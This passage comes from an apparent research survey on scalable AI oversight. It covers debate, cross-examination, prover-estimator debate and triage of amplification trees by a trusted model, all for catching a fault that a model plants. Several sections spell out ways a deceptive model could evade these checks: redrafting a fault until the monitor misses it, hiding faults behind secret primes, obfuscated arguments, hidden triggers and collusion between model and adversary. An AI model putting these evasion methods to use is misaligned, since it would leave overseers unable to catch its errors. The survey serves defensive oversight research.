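Computer scientists have used much the same search to check work done on machines they don't trust. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) consider a client with a weak computer who sends the same program to several powerful servers. If the servers return different results, the client can work out which one is correct, as long as at least one server is honest. They call this refereed delegation of computation.

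With two servers, the client first asks each for the state of its computation halfway through. If the states match, the disagreement started in the second half, and if they differ, it started in the first. The client keeps halving until it finds a step that both servers begin in the same state but end in different states. It then runs that step itself to see which server got it wrong. A program with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. A later version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a working prototype for Windows programs, tested on live cloud servers.

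This works like the prime-counting game, except that neither server needs insight. Both have run the whole program, so they only have to compare records, and p is effectively 1. The method therefore requires a second full run. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapt it to neural network training in *Verde*. The referee narrows a dispute to one training step and then to one operation within that step, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They estimate the total overhead at two to ten times the computation of the program itself, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof of correctness. But if every server is dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result, so the method fails when they all collude.

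Refereed delegation also needs honest runs to match exactly. Arun and colleagues found that even ordinary arithmetic can make them differ, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they wrote a software library that makes every chip use the same order. Amplification trees have a bigger problem, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. Two honest runs may split the same question in different ways, and the first difference between them may be a harmless choice of wording.

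An operator could record the random numbers used at every node and rerun the model with them. This would expose anyone who had edited the log afterwards, but it would not expose a fault the model had planted, because the rerun would reproduce it.

Irving and colleagues noticed a related weakness in their own proposal. If each step of a simulation involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that any single step looks plausible to a judge who checks it, even though the final result is very improbable.

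### Buying certainty with machine work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, study computations that may include steps that depend on human judgement, such as whether a scientific study has an obvious flaw. Their debates are "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is.

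In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out a record of the whole computation. Bob reruns the computation and names a step that doesn't follow from the earlier entries it relies on. The judge reads those entries and checks the step. A step that fails this check is a planted fault rather than an inherited error, so it is the right target for an audit. If the computation has T steps, each debater does work proportional to T log T, where the log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in the record. The judge needs at most one human judgement, however large T is. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

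So little human work is needed because the debaters predict what people would say at every other step. In the running example, Bob would make about a million such predictions and a person would check one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much skill, since the debaters have to simulate human judgement very accurately on any question.

They also have a version for judgements on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because its method is flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree with that decision, say three in four. If Bob disputes this, human raters vote on the study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them agree with her. The number of ratings depends on how strongly the final answer responds to small shifts in human opinion, but not on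 the length of the computation. Even when the answer responds only mildly, the formula in their protocol gives about 20 million ratings for one disputed step. A tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough, but an auditor with 200 reviews can't use this version as it stands.

The simpler protocol suits an explicit tree because the record already exists, and having a critic read it should cost about as much as producing it did. At a guessed one cent per model call, reading all 1,111,111 nodes in the running example would cost about $11,000. That could be a reasonable price for raising the chance of detection from 0.018% to near certainty, if the critic can recognise a wrong step when it reads one.

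For an implicit tree, the debaters would first have to write out the whole tree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) identifies this as the drawback of the earlier method. At twelve levels, with the same guess of one cent per call, it would cost about $11 billion. Li and colleagues call the running time "infeasible in most cases". The original form of debate avoids writing out the whole tree by generating only the nodes next to the path. In the running example, that is the top node and ten subanswers at each of six levels, or 61 nodes in all. But the critic then has to pick each branch without seeing what lies below it, and a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can find.

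### Holding a debater to its story

In the prime-counting game, Alice's claims are numbers, so she can't reinterpret them later. Claims in ordinary language are easier to reinterpret. Suppose Alice is defending the figure of 1,400 people over 65. If Bob challenges the register lookup, she might reply that she meant people who haven't had a dose yet, of whom there really are 1,400. If he objects that the plan leaves out people who have already had one dose, she might reply that she meant everybody. Either reply could satisfy a judge who follows only one branch, although the two contradict each other.

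*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019, in which people argued about tricky physics questions in front of judges who didn't know the answers. In the early free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions or changed the subject, and even smart judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably pick the right answer. Making the debaters focus on one claim at a time made evasion harder, but it also made ambiguity a bigger problem. A dishonest debater would wait to see which part of the argument came under attack and then claim to have meant whatever was most convenient.

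Their remedy is cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, such as just after the opponent made its argument. Alice's copy doesn't know which branch Bob later chose, so it can't fit its answer to that branch. Bob can then quote the answer to the judge. If Alice's copies always give the same meaning, she is committed to it, and Bob can attack the part of her argument that needs the other meaning. If they give different meanings, Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

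People need a workaround to do this, such as having each side play as a team of two, but an operator can easily do it with a language model by rerunning the same model with the later messages removed.

Irving and colleagues had already seen how much commitment matters in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents revealed a few pixels to the judge, a simple classifier that had to identify the digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels revealed, but the lying agent did much better if it didn't have to commit to its claim in advance.

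In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. The judge could never read such a solution, but can ask separate copies of Alice about separate parts of it and check that their answers are consistent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same idea to let the judge read only the disputed part of Alice's record.

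An explicit tree needs less cross-examination, because a sealed log fixes every answer before the critic chooses a branch. Cross-examination would mainly help settle what the words in a node mean. On an implicit tree, it also has to stop the model from inventing each node to suit the path so far. But it only makes the model's account consistent. A model that had prepared a coherent false story in advance would pass, and the critic would still have to find the flaw in that story.

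## The case for letting a trusted model read first

In debate, the critic has to choose a branch at every level, and one wrong choice usually means missing the fault. Triage avoids this by having a model read every node, which is possible if the operators kept a log. At one cent per call, this costs about $11,000 in the running example, and people can then use their 200 reviews on the nodes that look worst. The model has to be trusted, meaning that the overseers have reason to believe it isn't trying to hide faults. In practice that probably means an older or smaller model than the one that built the tree.

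Triage doesn't rely on inherited errors. In the vaccine example, the model would read a register listing 4,100 people next to an answer of 1,400. The mismatch would be just as visible at the bottom of the tree as near the top, even if the wrong number had changed nothing further up.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI similarly ran a critic model over ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated flawless, and asked people to look again wherever the critic flagged a problem. In 24% of these cases, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated such answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly lower rating. Some of this fourfold gain probably comes from the critique showing people where to look, rather than from choosing better answers to review. But people also found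 more real problems when they started with the answers whose critiques scored highest.

### Recall, false alarms and the budget

A triage model can miss a fault, or it can flag a sound node. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which studies models that check mathematical solutions step by step, calls these mistakes under-critical and over-critical. Write r for the model's recall, the chance that it flags the planted fault, and f for its false-alarm rate, the share of sound nodes that it flags. The model then flags about fN nodes. If that is more than people can read, they pick n of them at random, and the detection probability is

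$$r \times \frac{n}{fN} = \frac{n}{N} \times \frac{r}{f}.$$

So triage multiplies the chance of catching the fault by r/f, the model's recall divided by its false alarm rate. A model with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags about 11,100 nodes, and reviewing 200 of them gives a 1.7% chance of catching the fault. That is still low, but it is 95 times better than random reading, with no extra human time.

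| False-alarm rate | Sound nodes flagged | Detection at 95% recall | Detection at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111,111 | 0.17% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 11,111 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,111 | 17% | 9% |
| 0.018% | 200 | 95% | 50% |

For a 95% chance of detection, the model can wrongly flag no more than about 0.018% of sound nodes, or one in 5,556, because at a higher rate people can't read everything it flags. Above that rate, cutting false alarms by a factor of ten makes detection ten times as likely, while raising recall from 50% to 95% less than doubles the chance.

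The usual scores for step checkers don't reflect this. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* uses the harmonic mean of a checker's success rates on flawed and sound work. A model with 95% recall and 1% false alarms scores 97% on that measure, while one with 50% recall and 0.018% false alarms scores only 67%, even though the second is 29 times as likely to get the fault in front of a person. Asking a model to be more suspicious can backfire for the same reason. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a prompt aimed at missing steps raised detection from 79% to 90% but also raised false alarms from 20% to 50%, so the ratio of recall to false alarms (r/f) fell from about 4 to 1.8.

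Intrusion detection has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-alarm rate of around one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson thought a security officer who got 100 false alarms a day would soon stop reacting to any of them. The auditor's target is 18 times easier, because the 200 reviews will take place anyway and finding one fault among 199 false alarms would be an excellent result. However, readers must take the last node as seriously as the first.

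The model can also score each node, so that people read the 200 worst instead of a random selection of flagged nodes. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) compared two scores for a model's answers to maths problems. One was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. The other came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations as it judged the answer. When people had time to review only 5% of answers, choosing them by the probe's score caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than choosing them by the probability of "yes", depending on the model and the problems.

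Gulati and Wunder also explain why AUROC, the standard measure of a ranking, can mislead an auditor. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. They prove that it reflects recall averaged over every possible review budget. Suppose two triage models both have an AUROC of 0.99. One always ranks the fault around 11,000th, so nobody reads it. The other ranks it first 98% of the time and puts it in a random place otherwise, so people catch it 98% of the time. An auditor who can read 0.018% of the tree has to measure recall at that budget, not at 5%, which would be more than 55,000 reviews here.

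### Checking the flagged nodes again

Machine reading doesn't count against the review budget, so a more careful model can recheck what the first one flagged. Rechecking the 11,100 flagged nodes at a dollar each costs about as much as spending a cent on every node in the tree. If the second check also has 95% recall and 1% false alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the first model's, about 111 false alarms remain. People can read them all, and detection rises from 1.7% to 90%. The chance that several independent checks all make the same mistake falls exponentially with the number of checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applies this rule to repeated checks of mathematical reasoning.

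Real checks are unlikely to be independent, because a sound node that looks odd to one model will often look odd to another. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), one model looks for mistakes by AI agents that operate a phone, and another rechecks each suspected mistake. The recheck raised the share of correct flags from 87.2% to 90.8% with almost no loss of recall, so it removed about a third of the false flags. A similar cut in the running example would leave about 7,700 flags and raise detection to only 2.5%. The comparison is rough because the first model in *AndroidFlux* was already tuned to avoid false flags, so the ones easiest to catch were probably gone before the recheck.

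Grouping flags that have a common cause also helps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that 44% of a step checker's false alarms were propagated errors. Typically, the checker wrongly flagged an early statement and then flagged a long run of later ones that depended on it. A person who clears the early statement can dismiss the whole run. If 44% of the flags in the running example disappeared this way, detection would rise to about 3%.

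### Following the worst score down the tree

An implicit tree has no log to read. *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a way to expand only the suspicious part. IDA, short for iterated distillation and amplification, is another name for iterated amplification. A person splits a question in two, and the model in training answers both halves. An adversary, a second model trained to predict how good those answers are, scores them. The procedure then splits the worse-scoring half again and accepts the model's direct answer to the other. Because the scores include a little randomness, it sometimes splits the better-looking half instead.

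Hubinger mainly wanted to save human effort during training by directing it to where the model was likely to be wrong. But he points out that the same adversary could help people find errors in the finished model's reasoning. With a perfect scorer, the work this guided descent takes is proportional to the depth of the tree, while the work of unfolding everything is proportional to its size. In the running example, finding the faulty leaf takes 60 scores and seven human reviews. A twelve-level tree has a million times as many nodes but needs only 120 scores and 13 reviews.

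Like a debate critic, a scorer that picks the right branch 90% of the time reaches the faulty leaf only 53% of the time. Since scoring takes little compute, the auditor can follow the two worst-scoring branches at every split, which gives people 127 nodes to read. If the right branch is one of those two 95% of the time, the chance of reaching the fault rises to 74%.

Guided descent and triage also work well together. Suppose the auditor follows the worst score for only two levels and then has the trusted model read everything below. That part of the tree has 11,111 nodes, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 111 flags. People can read all of them, plus the 11 nodes in the top two levels. If each of the two choices is right 90% of the time and triage has 95% recall, the detection probability is

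$$0.9^2 \times 0.95 \approx 77\%.$$

With the same error rates, full descent reaches 53% and triage alone reaches 1.7%. The 90% figure is the weak point, because the questions near the top are the hardest to judge, and the scorer can choose well there only if the fault has changed the answers it sees.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested a method similar to guided descent on logs from teams of AI agents that had failed at a task. OpenAI's GPT-4o read a log, picked the half that seemed to contain the decisive mistake, and repeated this on the chosen half until one step was left. On logs of up to 130 steps from a hand-built system, it identified the right step 6.9% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing. For a log of 64 steps, that would mean picking the right half about 64% of the time at each split. On other logs of at most ten steps,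 it did worse than guessing unless it was given the correct final answer. Reading the longer logs one step at a time was slightly more accurate, at 7.9%, but used two and a half times as much text. On the longest logs, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

These results are probably too pessimistic for amplification trees, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a branch has its own question and answer to judge, which half a log lacks. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to supply the missing structure by having one model turn the log into a graph and another follow the graph, opening log entries as needed. In the tests by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o got its best result on the longer logs, 12.3%, with a method much like the combination above. The model named the agent at fault from the whole log, then went through only that agent's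 steps one by one.

Hubinger warns that the scheme could fail if either the model or the adversary became much stronger than the other, and suggests letting each call the other for help. He also worries that the two might cooperate. If training had left them with goals of their own, they could make it arbitrarily unlikely that anyone would consult a person about a particular question. Even without cooperation, the adversary could fail to find a hidden trigger. A model might behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. An adversary that can't factor the number can't produce the input that would expose the model. Hubinger offers no solution to cooperation or hidden triggers.

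Using a trusted model as the scorer makes cooperation much less likely, if the trust is justified. But trusted models are usually weaker, which widens the gap in strength. Hidden triggers matter less on an explicit tree, because the fault is already in the log and the scorer only has to recognise it.

### A fault written for the triage model

All these figures depend on recall staying fixed. A placer who can run the triage model can privately rewrite a fault until the model doesn't flag it. If the model misses one fault in 20, then 59 independent drafts give the placer a 95% chance of finding one that it misses. The model will still show 95% recall on a test set, but its recall on the placer's fault will be close to zero. Triage is then worse than random reading, because people spend all their reviews on flagged nodes and the fault isn't one of them. The two methods break even when recall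 on the placer's faults equals the false-alarm rate, here 1%.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors do a mild version of this. The contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the rule, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both AI critics and the research team to find. A placer could be stricter and use only faults that the critic misses every time.

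*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that many oversight schemes use helper models to train or check a main model, and that these schemes fail if the main model learns to exploit the helpers. It rates the risk for amplification as only medium when the model learns by imitation, because such a model has little incentive to exploit its helpers, even though it is highly able to. Penalising the model for every flagged node would create that incentive, so triage scores are probably best kept out of training.

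One defence is to train the triage model on faults written to fool it. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator corrupts correct reasoning steps so that a step checker still accepts them, and the checker learns to reject the results. This should make it harder for the placer to get a fault through, but the placer chooses its faults after the training has finished. Even if recall rose to 99.9%, about 3,000 independent drafts, costing $30 at one cent each, would give the placer a 95% chance of finding a fault that gets through.

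The auditor could also keep five trusted models and draw one at random after sealing the log. To be sure of escaping detection, the placer would then need a fault that all five miss. If each model independently missed one fault in 20, finding such a fault would take around three million drafts. But models trained on much the same text tend to miss the same faults, so the real number could be far lower.

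### Keeping some reviews for random checks

The usual reply to this objection is to use part of the budget to check nodes that the triage model passed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* describes such a protocol for training. A screening model flags answers it classifies as wrong, and a more expensive judge, who may be a person, reviews every flagged answer and a small random share of the rest. The protocol draws that random share after the answers and flags are fixed. If the judge finds an error that the screening model passed, the trainers can penalise both that model and the one that gave the answer, so leaving an error unflagged doesn't exempt either model from a penalty.

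In the running example the judge couldn't review all 11,100 flagged nodes, but the auditor can still divide the 200 reviews.

| Reviews of flagged nodes | Random reviews | Chance of catching a fault the model catches 95% of the time | Chance of catching a fault the model always misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.7% | 0% |
| 150 | 50 | 1.3% | 0.0045% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.86% | 0.009% |
| 0 | 200 | 0.018% | 0.018% |

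Splitting the reading evenly between triage and random selection is always at least half as good as using either alone, whatever the placer knows. But half of 0.018% is 0.009%, so a placer who has fooled the triage model still escapes more than 99.99% of the time.

Random reviews are much better at finding a triage model's common mistakes than its rare ones, as with any errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used 200 human labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam, with a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. It divided the labels among bands of model confidence in proportion to the number of answers in each band. This estimate is accurate enough to judge a triage model's general quality, but in the running example, 2.5% of the nodes is almost 28,000.

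These reviews can also help the auditor choose between triage models. *PairAudit* (2026) uses part of a fixed human review budget to test whether a new ranking should replace the old one, and the nodes people read for the test still count as reviewed. This works if errors are common enough for a small sample to show which ranking finds more of them. With a single planted fault, people would most likely find only sound nodes under either ranking.

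Results from different trees can be pooled as long as the same triage model scores them, but measuring rare misses takes many reviews. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* estimates overall quality by weighting each randomly reviewed answer by one over its chance of selection, and warns that the estimate becomes very noisy when that chance is small. With 100 random reviews per tree, each reviewed node stands for about 11,000 nodes, so finding a single miss moves the estimate for that tree from zero to about 11,000. After a thousand trees, the auditor would have 100,000 random reviews, which at 15 minutes each is more than 12 years of one person's work. If those reviews found no faults, the rule of three would still allow about 33 faulty nodes in the average tree.

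## Can anyone locate the fault?

Debate and guided descent lead a person to the planted fault only if somebody can pick the right branch at each split. A critic that knows the subject will often be able to do this. But a dishonest debater can choose how to split the question, and may find a split that leaves even an expert unsure which half of the argument contains the fault.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that people arguing the dishonest side of a debate could often make an obfuscated argument, in which the opposing expert knew that the conclusion was false and that the argument had a fatal error, but couldn't find the error. Cross-examination had dealt with debaters who changed their meaning halfway through, but Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments.

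### Splitting a lie in half

Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the factoring challenge, has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one could keep narrowing the range until they had factored the number.

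The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains a mistake that nobody can locate. The judge then hears each debater accuse the other of an error that neither can point to. Checking a few steps doesn't help much, because every step of the honest argument is right and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a proof about primality tests is much easier to check than a search for factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence that it is correct. They are more worried about cases where the two arguments look alike.

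They also give a recipe for defending any false claim F in formal logic. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true, which the debater doesn't need to know. The debater then splits each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C.

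| Is A true? | Is the new statement true? | The only false claim among the four |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | B implies A |
| No | B is false | If B implies A, then A |
| Yes | C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| Yes | C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, about as many as there are leaves in the running example. Exactly one claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

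The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has many false assumptions to argue from.

### What happened in the physics debates

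As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument could be built for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easier way to find the flaws than reading every node, and at the early splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest trees had around 30 nodes each with less than half of each tree written out. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable. Such small differences matter because they compound. If an argument needs 30 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 74% chance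 of being right. At 96% per step, the chance falls to 29%.

This evidence is fairly thin. It comes from a handful of trees, and the team that studied them also judged how hard the flaws were to find. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

Still, experts could plausibly struggle to locate the fault, because they may know the answer from long experience with similar problems or from concepts that a lay judge doesn't have. If the argument breaks the question down differently, they can tell that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is to blame. Barnes and Christiano expect the same problem with a model that has learned its own shortcuts.

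### When only random descent is left

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if choosing branches at random would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. This could hold because the argument is small, or because it is robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. The running example is large, and it isn't robust if one bad leaf can make its conclusion wrong. In that case, debate does no better than random spot-checks if the critic can't tell which branch contains the flaw.

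Barnes and Christiano think that if debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions in MA. This class contains, roughly, the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check with a fast program that can make random choices. That is far less than the results on PSPACE and NEXP implied for debaters with unlimited computing power.

Anyone with enough computing power to check that many steps could also skip the debate. Barnes and Christiano suggest that both debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human could look for flaws in every step, which is model triage when applied to an explicit tree.

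Amplification has the same weakness even without debaters. A reply under *Debate update* explains that a model may split a question into subquestions it can't answer. We can't always tell the resulting tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

### Who knows where the fault is?

A planted fault differs from these physics arguments because the placer changed one particular node and knows which one.

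| Who can locate the fault? | Example | How the critic chooses branches |
|---|---|---|
| The placer and the critic | 1,400 people where the register lists 4,100 | By following the wrong answers |
| Only the placer | A number whose factors only its maker knows | At random |
| Nobody | RSA-2048 and the physics arguments | At random |

A planted fault can't belong in the bottom row. A model could still deceive people with an argument whose flaw the model itself can't locate, but it would do this by choosing a bad way to split the question, not by altering one node of an honest tree.

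A placer could hide a fault from the critic if it secretly picks a 300-digit prime and a 310-digit prime, and multiplies them. It then presents a tree whose conclusion is that the product has no factor of up to 300 digits, apart from 1. Each node covers a range of possible factors and splits it into ten by fixing the next digit. Each leaf is the claim that a single number doesn't divide the product.

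Exactly one leaf is wrong, and a person with suitable software could confirm this in seconds. But the path to that leaf gives the digits of the secret prime, one per level. A critic can run a primality test and be practically certain that there is a fault, but would still have to guess at all 300 splits to find it.

This trick needs a tree with 10^300 leaves, which nobody could write out. In a log of 1,111,111 nodes, a computer could try the division at every leaf. So a secret that defeats debate on an implicit tree may be useless against triage when the tree is written out in full. The placer could instead stop after six levels, at leaves such as "no 300-digit factor begins with 314159". That tree would fit in a log, but people who read the false leaf couldn't tell it from the others. The auditor should probably reject any tree whose leaves nobody can check.

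### Letting the critic be unsure

A critic may be able to tell that an argument is untrustworthy without knowing where it fails. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code probably has many bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and most likely the programmer can't either. A sensible reviewer would have little confidence in the code until the programmer provided better evidence that it worked.

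The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* turns this into a game in which Alice, the prover, defends an answer and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely her claims are to be true.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim at the top is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
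3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol compares Bob's estimate for the main claim with what his new probabilities imply. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses if it is in the other direction. The amount depends on the size of the difference.
5. Alice chooses which subclaim to debate next, and the process repeats from step 2.
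6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from that verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the older form of debate, the critic had to choose the branch, so an honest critic lost if it couldn't find the flaw. Now Alice chooses the branch, and she earns something from these comparisons only if she finds a mistake in Bob's probabilities.

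Suppose Alice has made ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice can pick one for a person to judge and say that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high.

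If Alice knows which subclaim is false, she can pick one of the other nine, say that 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 every time. This also steers the judge away from the fault. The protocol therefore works much better when nobody can locate the flaw than when only Alice can.

### Why the argument has to be stable

An honest Alice must also be able to beat a dishonest Bob. Suppose she correctly claims that a drug works, and Bob says this is only 10% likely. She splits her claim into claims about individual studies. If Bob is honest about the studies, his new probabilities contradict his first estimate and Alice collects a reward. If he lies about them too, she picks the study where his estimate is furthest from the truth. Eventually Bob has to contradict himself, or a person judges a claim he has lied about.

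This works less well if Bob can spread his lie across many subclaims. Suppose the main claim is true only if all ten subclaims are, and all ten are true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. His estimate for each subclaim is then off by only 10 percentage points, even though he gives the main claim no chance of being true. If he repeats this at each level, each estimate is off by one percentage point at the second level and by one in a million at the sixth.

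Alice therefore needs a stable way to split her claim. The stability condition is that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most ε, then

$$\Pr[\text{his answers lead to the wrong verdict on the main claim}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The number ρ is the same as the fractional block sensitivity in Li and colleagues' lottery. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. When ρ is 4, a complete lie at the top forces Bob to be wrong by at least one in 4,096 after six levels, rather than one in a million. The protocol also multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round, so catching Bob late makes up for everything Alice lost earlier.

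### What the theorem guarantees

If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and splits her claims stably, her average reward in a debate with d levels is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she is sometimes dishonest, some Bob can limit her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard her subclaims are. This limit on a dishonest Alice's reward holds even if her arguments are unstable.

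These rewards make honesty Alice's best strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. If the developers choose a small tolerance ε and Alice almost always has stable arguments she can support, she answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in any such equilibrium. With ε at 0.001, this still allows wrong answers to almost 0.5% of questions. A model that planted a fault in one tree in a thousand could stay within that limit, so the guarantee offers little protection against a model that waits for one important tree before planting a fault.

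*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that a suitable Bob exists, but doesn't give a practical way to train him. The method used in the proof needs the true answers at every step, and finding those would take exponential computing power. The bound on Bob's own work also contains the factor

$$q \cdot 2^{3q},$$

which is 128 for two subclaims but about 11 billion for ten. The theorem itself has needed repair as well. An early version had an error in its definition of stability, which the revision of July 2026 corrects.

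The guarantee also assumes that Bob can access what Alice knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that if the two are similar models, and Bob can see Alice's thoughts or context, she shouldn't be able to hide anything from him. He acknowledged that this fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

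This suggests that an audit should give the critic all the placer's working, including any random numbers it drew. If the secret primes appear there, the critic can use them to find the faulty leaf. A copy of the placer may be the best critic, but it is also a poor candidate for a trusted model.

Li and colleagues remove several of these limits. Because Bob chooses branches by lottery, he doesn't need to know what Alice knows. He can also object that her way of splitting a claim is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. Honesty is then each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question rather than to the average. If ρ is 4 at each of six levels and the final answer is wrong, 200 debates have at least a 4.8% chance of exposing a false claim when the judge reads only the last step of each.

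They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for people's verdicts but can't use knowledge of how people reach them. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find the flaw in a conjunctive tree.

### Has anyone avoided obfuscation?

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe prover-estimator debate as robust to obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, can no longer win with an argument too tangled for anyone to sort out, because Bob, the estimator, can give her claims low probabilities and she can't show that any of them is too low. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the method needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If no stable argument exists, Alice may lose even when she is honest, but she still has no reason to lie.

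In the comments, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but thought the paper's title was "a bit misleading". The problem she raised in 2020 was how to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. She had never claimed it was impossible to stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought that the new protocol doesn't solve the original examples, and that its stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Irving said he agreed with her first comment. The 2026 revision keeps the title, although the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

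How often an honest debater can find a stable argument is still an open question. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that one exists whenever the truth has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, since a majority can be right even if some are wrong. But they acknowledge that people need some reason to believe the evidence is independent. Barnes thinks it is easy to find things a model could know without having a stable argument for them, though such cases may be rare. She also concedes that the honest debaters in 2020 may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

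Barnes's objection is serious for an auditor. An auditor could sensibly reject every unstable tree before an irreversible decision, but would then also reject honest trees, perhaps including most that depend on long chains of reasoning. And no one can learn from a rejection where the fault is, or whether there is one.

Barnes would prefer a protocol that could recognise when the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. In the RSA-2048 example, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about primality tests is right, so their finding no flaw is evidence that it is, but finding no flaw in a claim about a range of possible factors is almost no evidence for that claim. One reader of *Debate update* suggested holding a further debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that an expert's reasons may be hard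 to defend. For example, a physicist may only be able to say that, after doing many problems, this approach feels messy.

### What the experiments have tested

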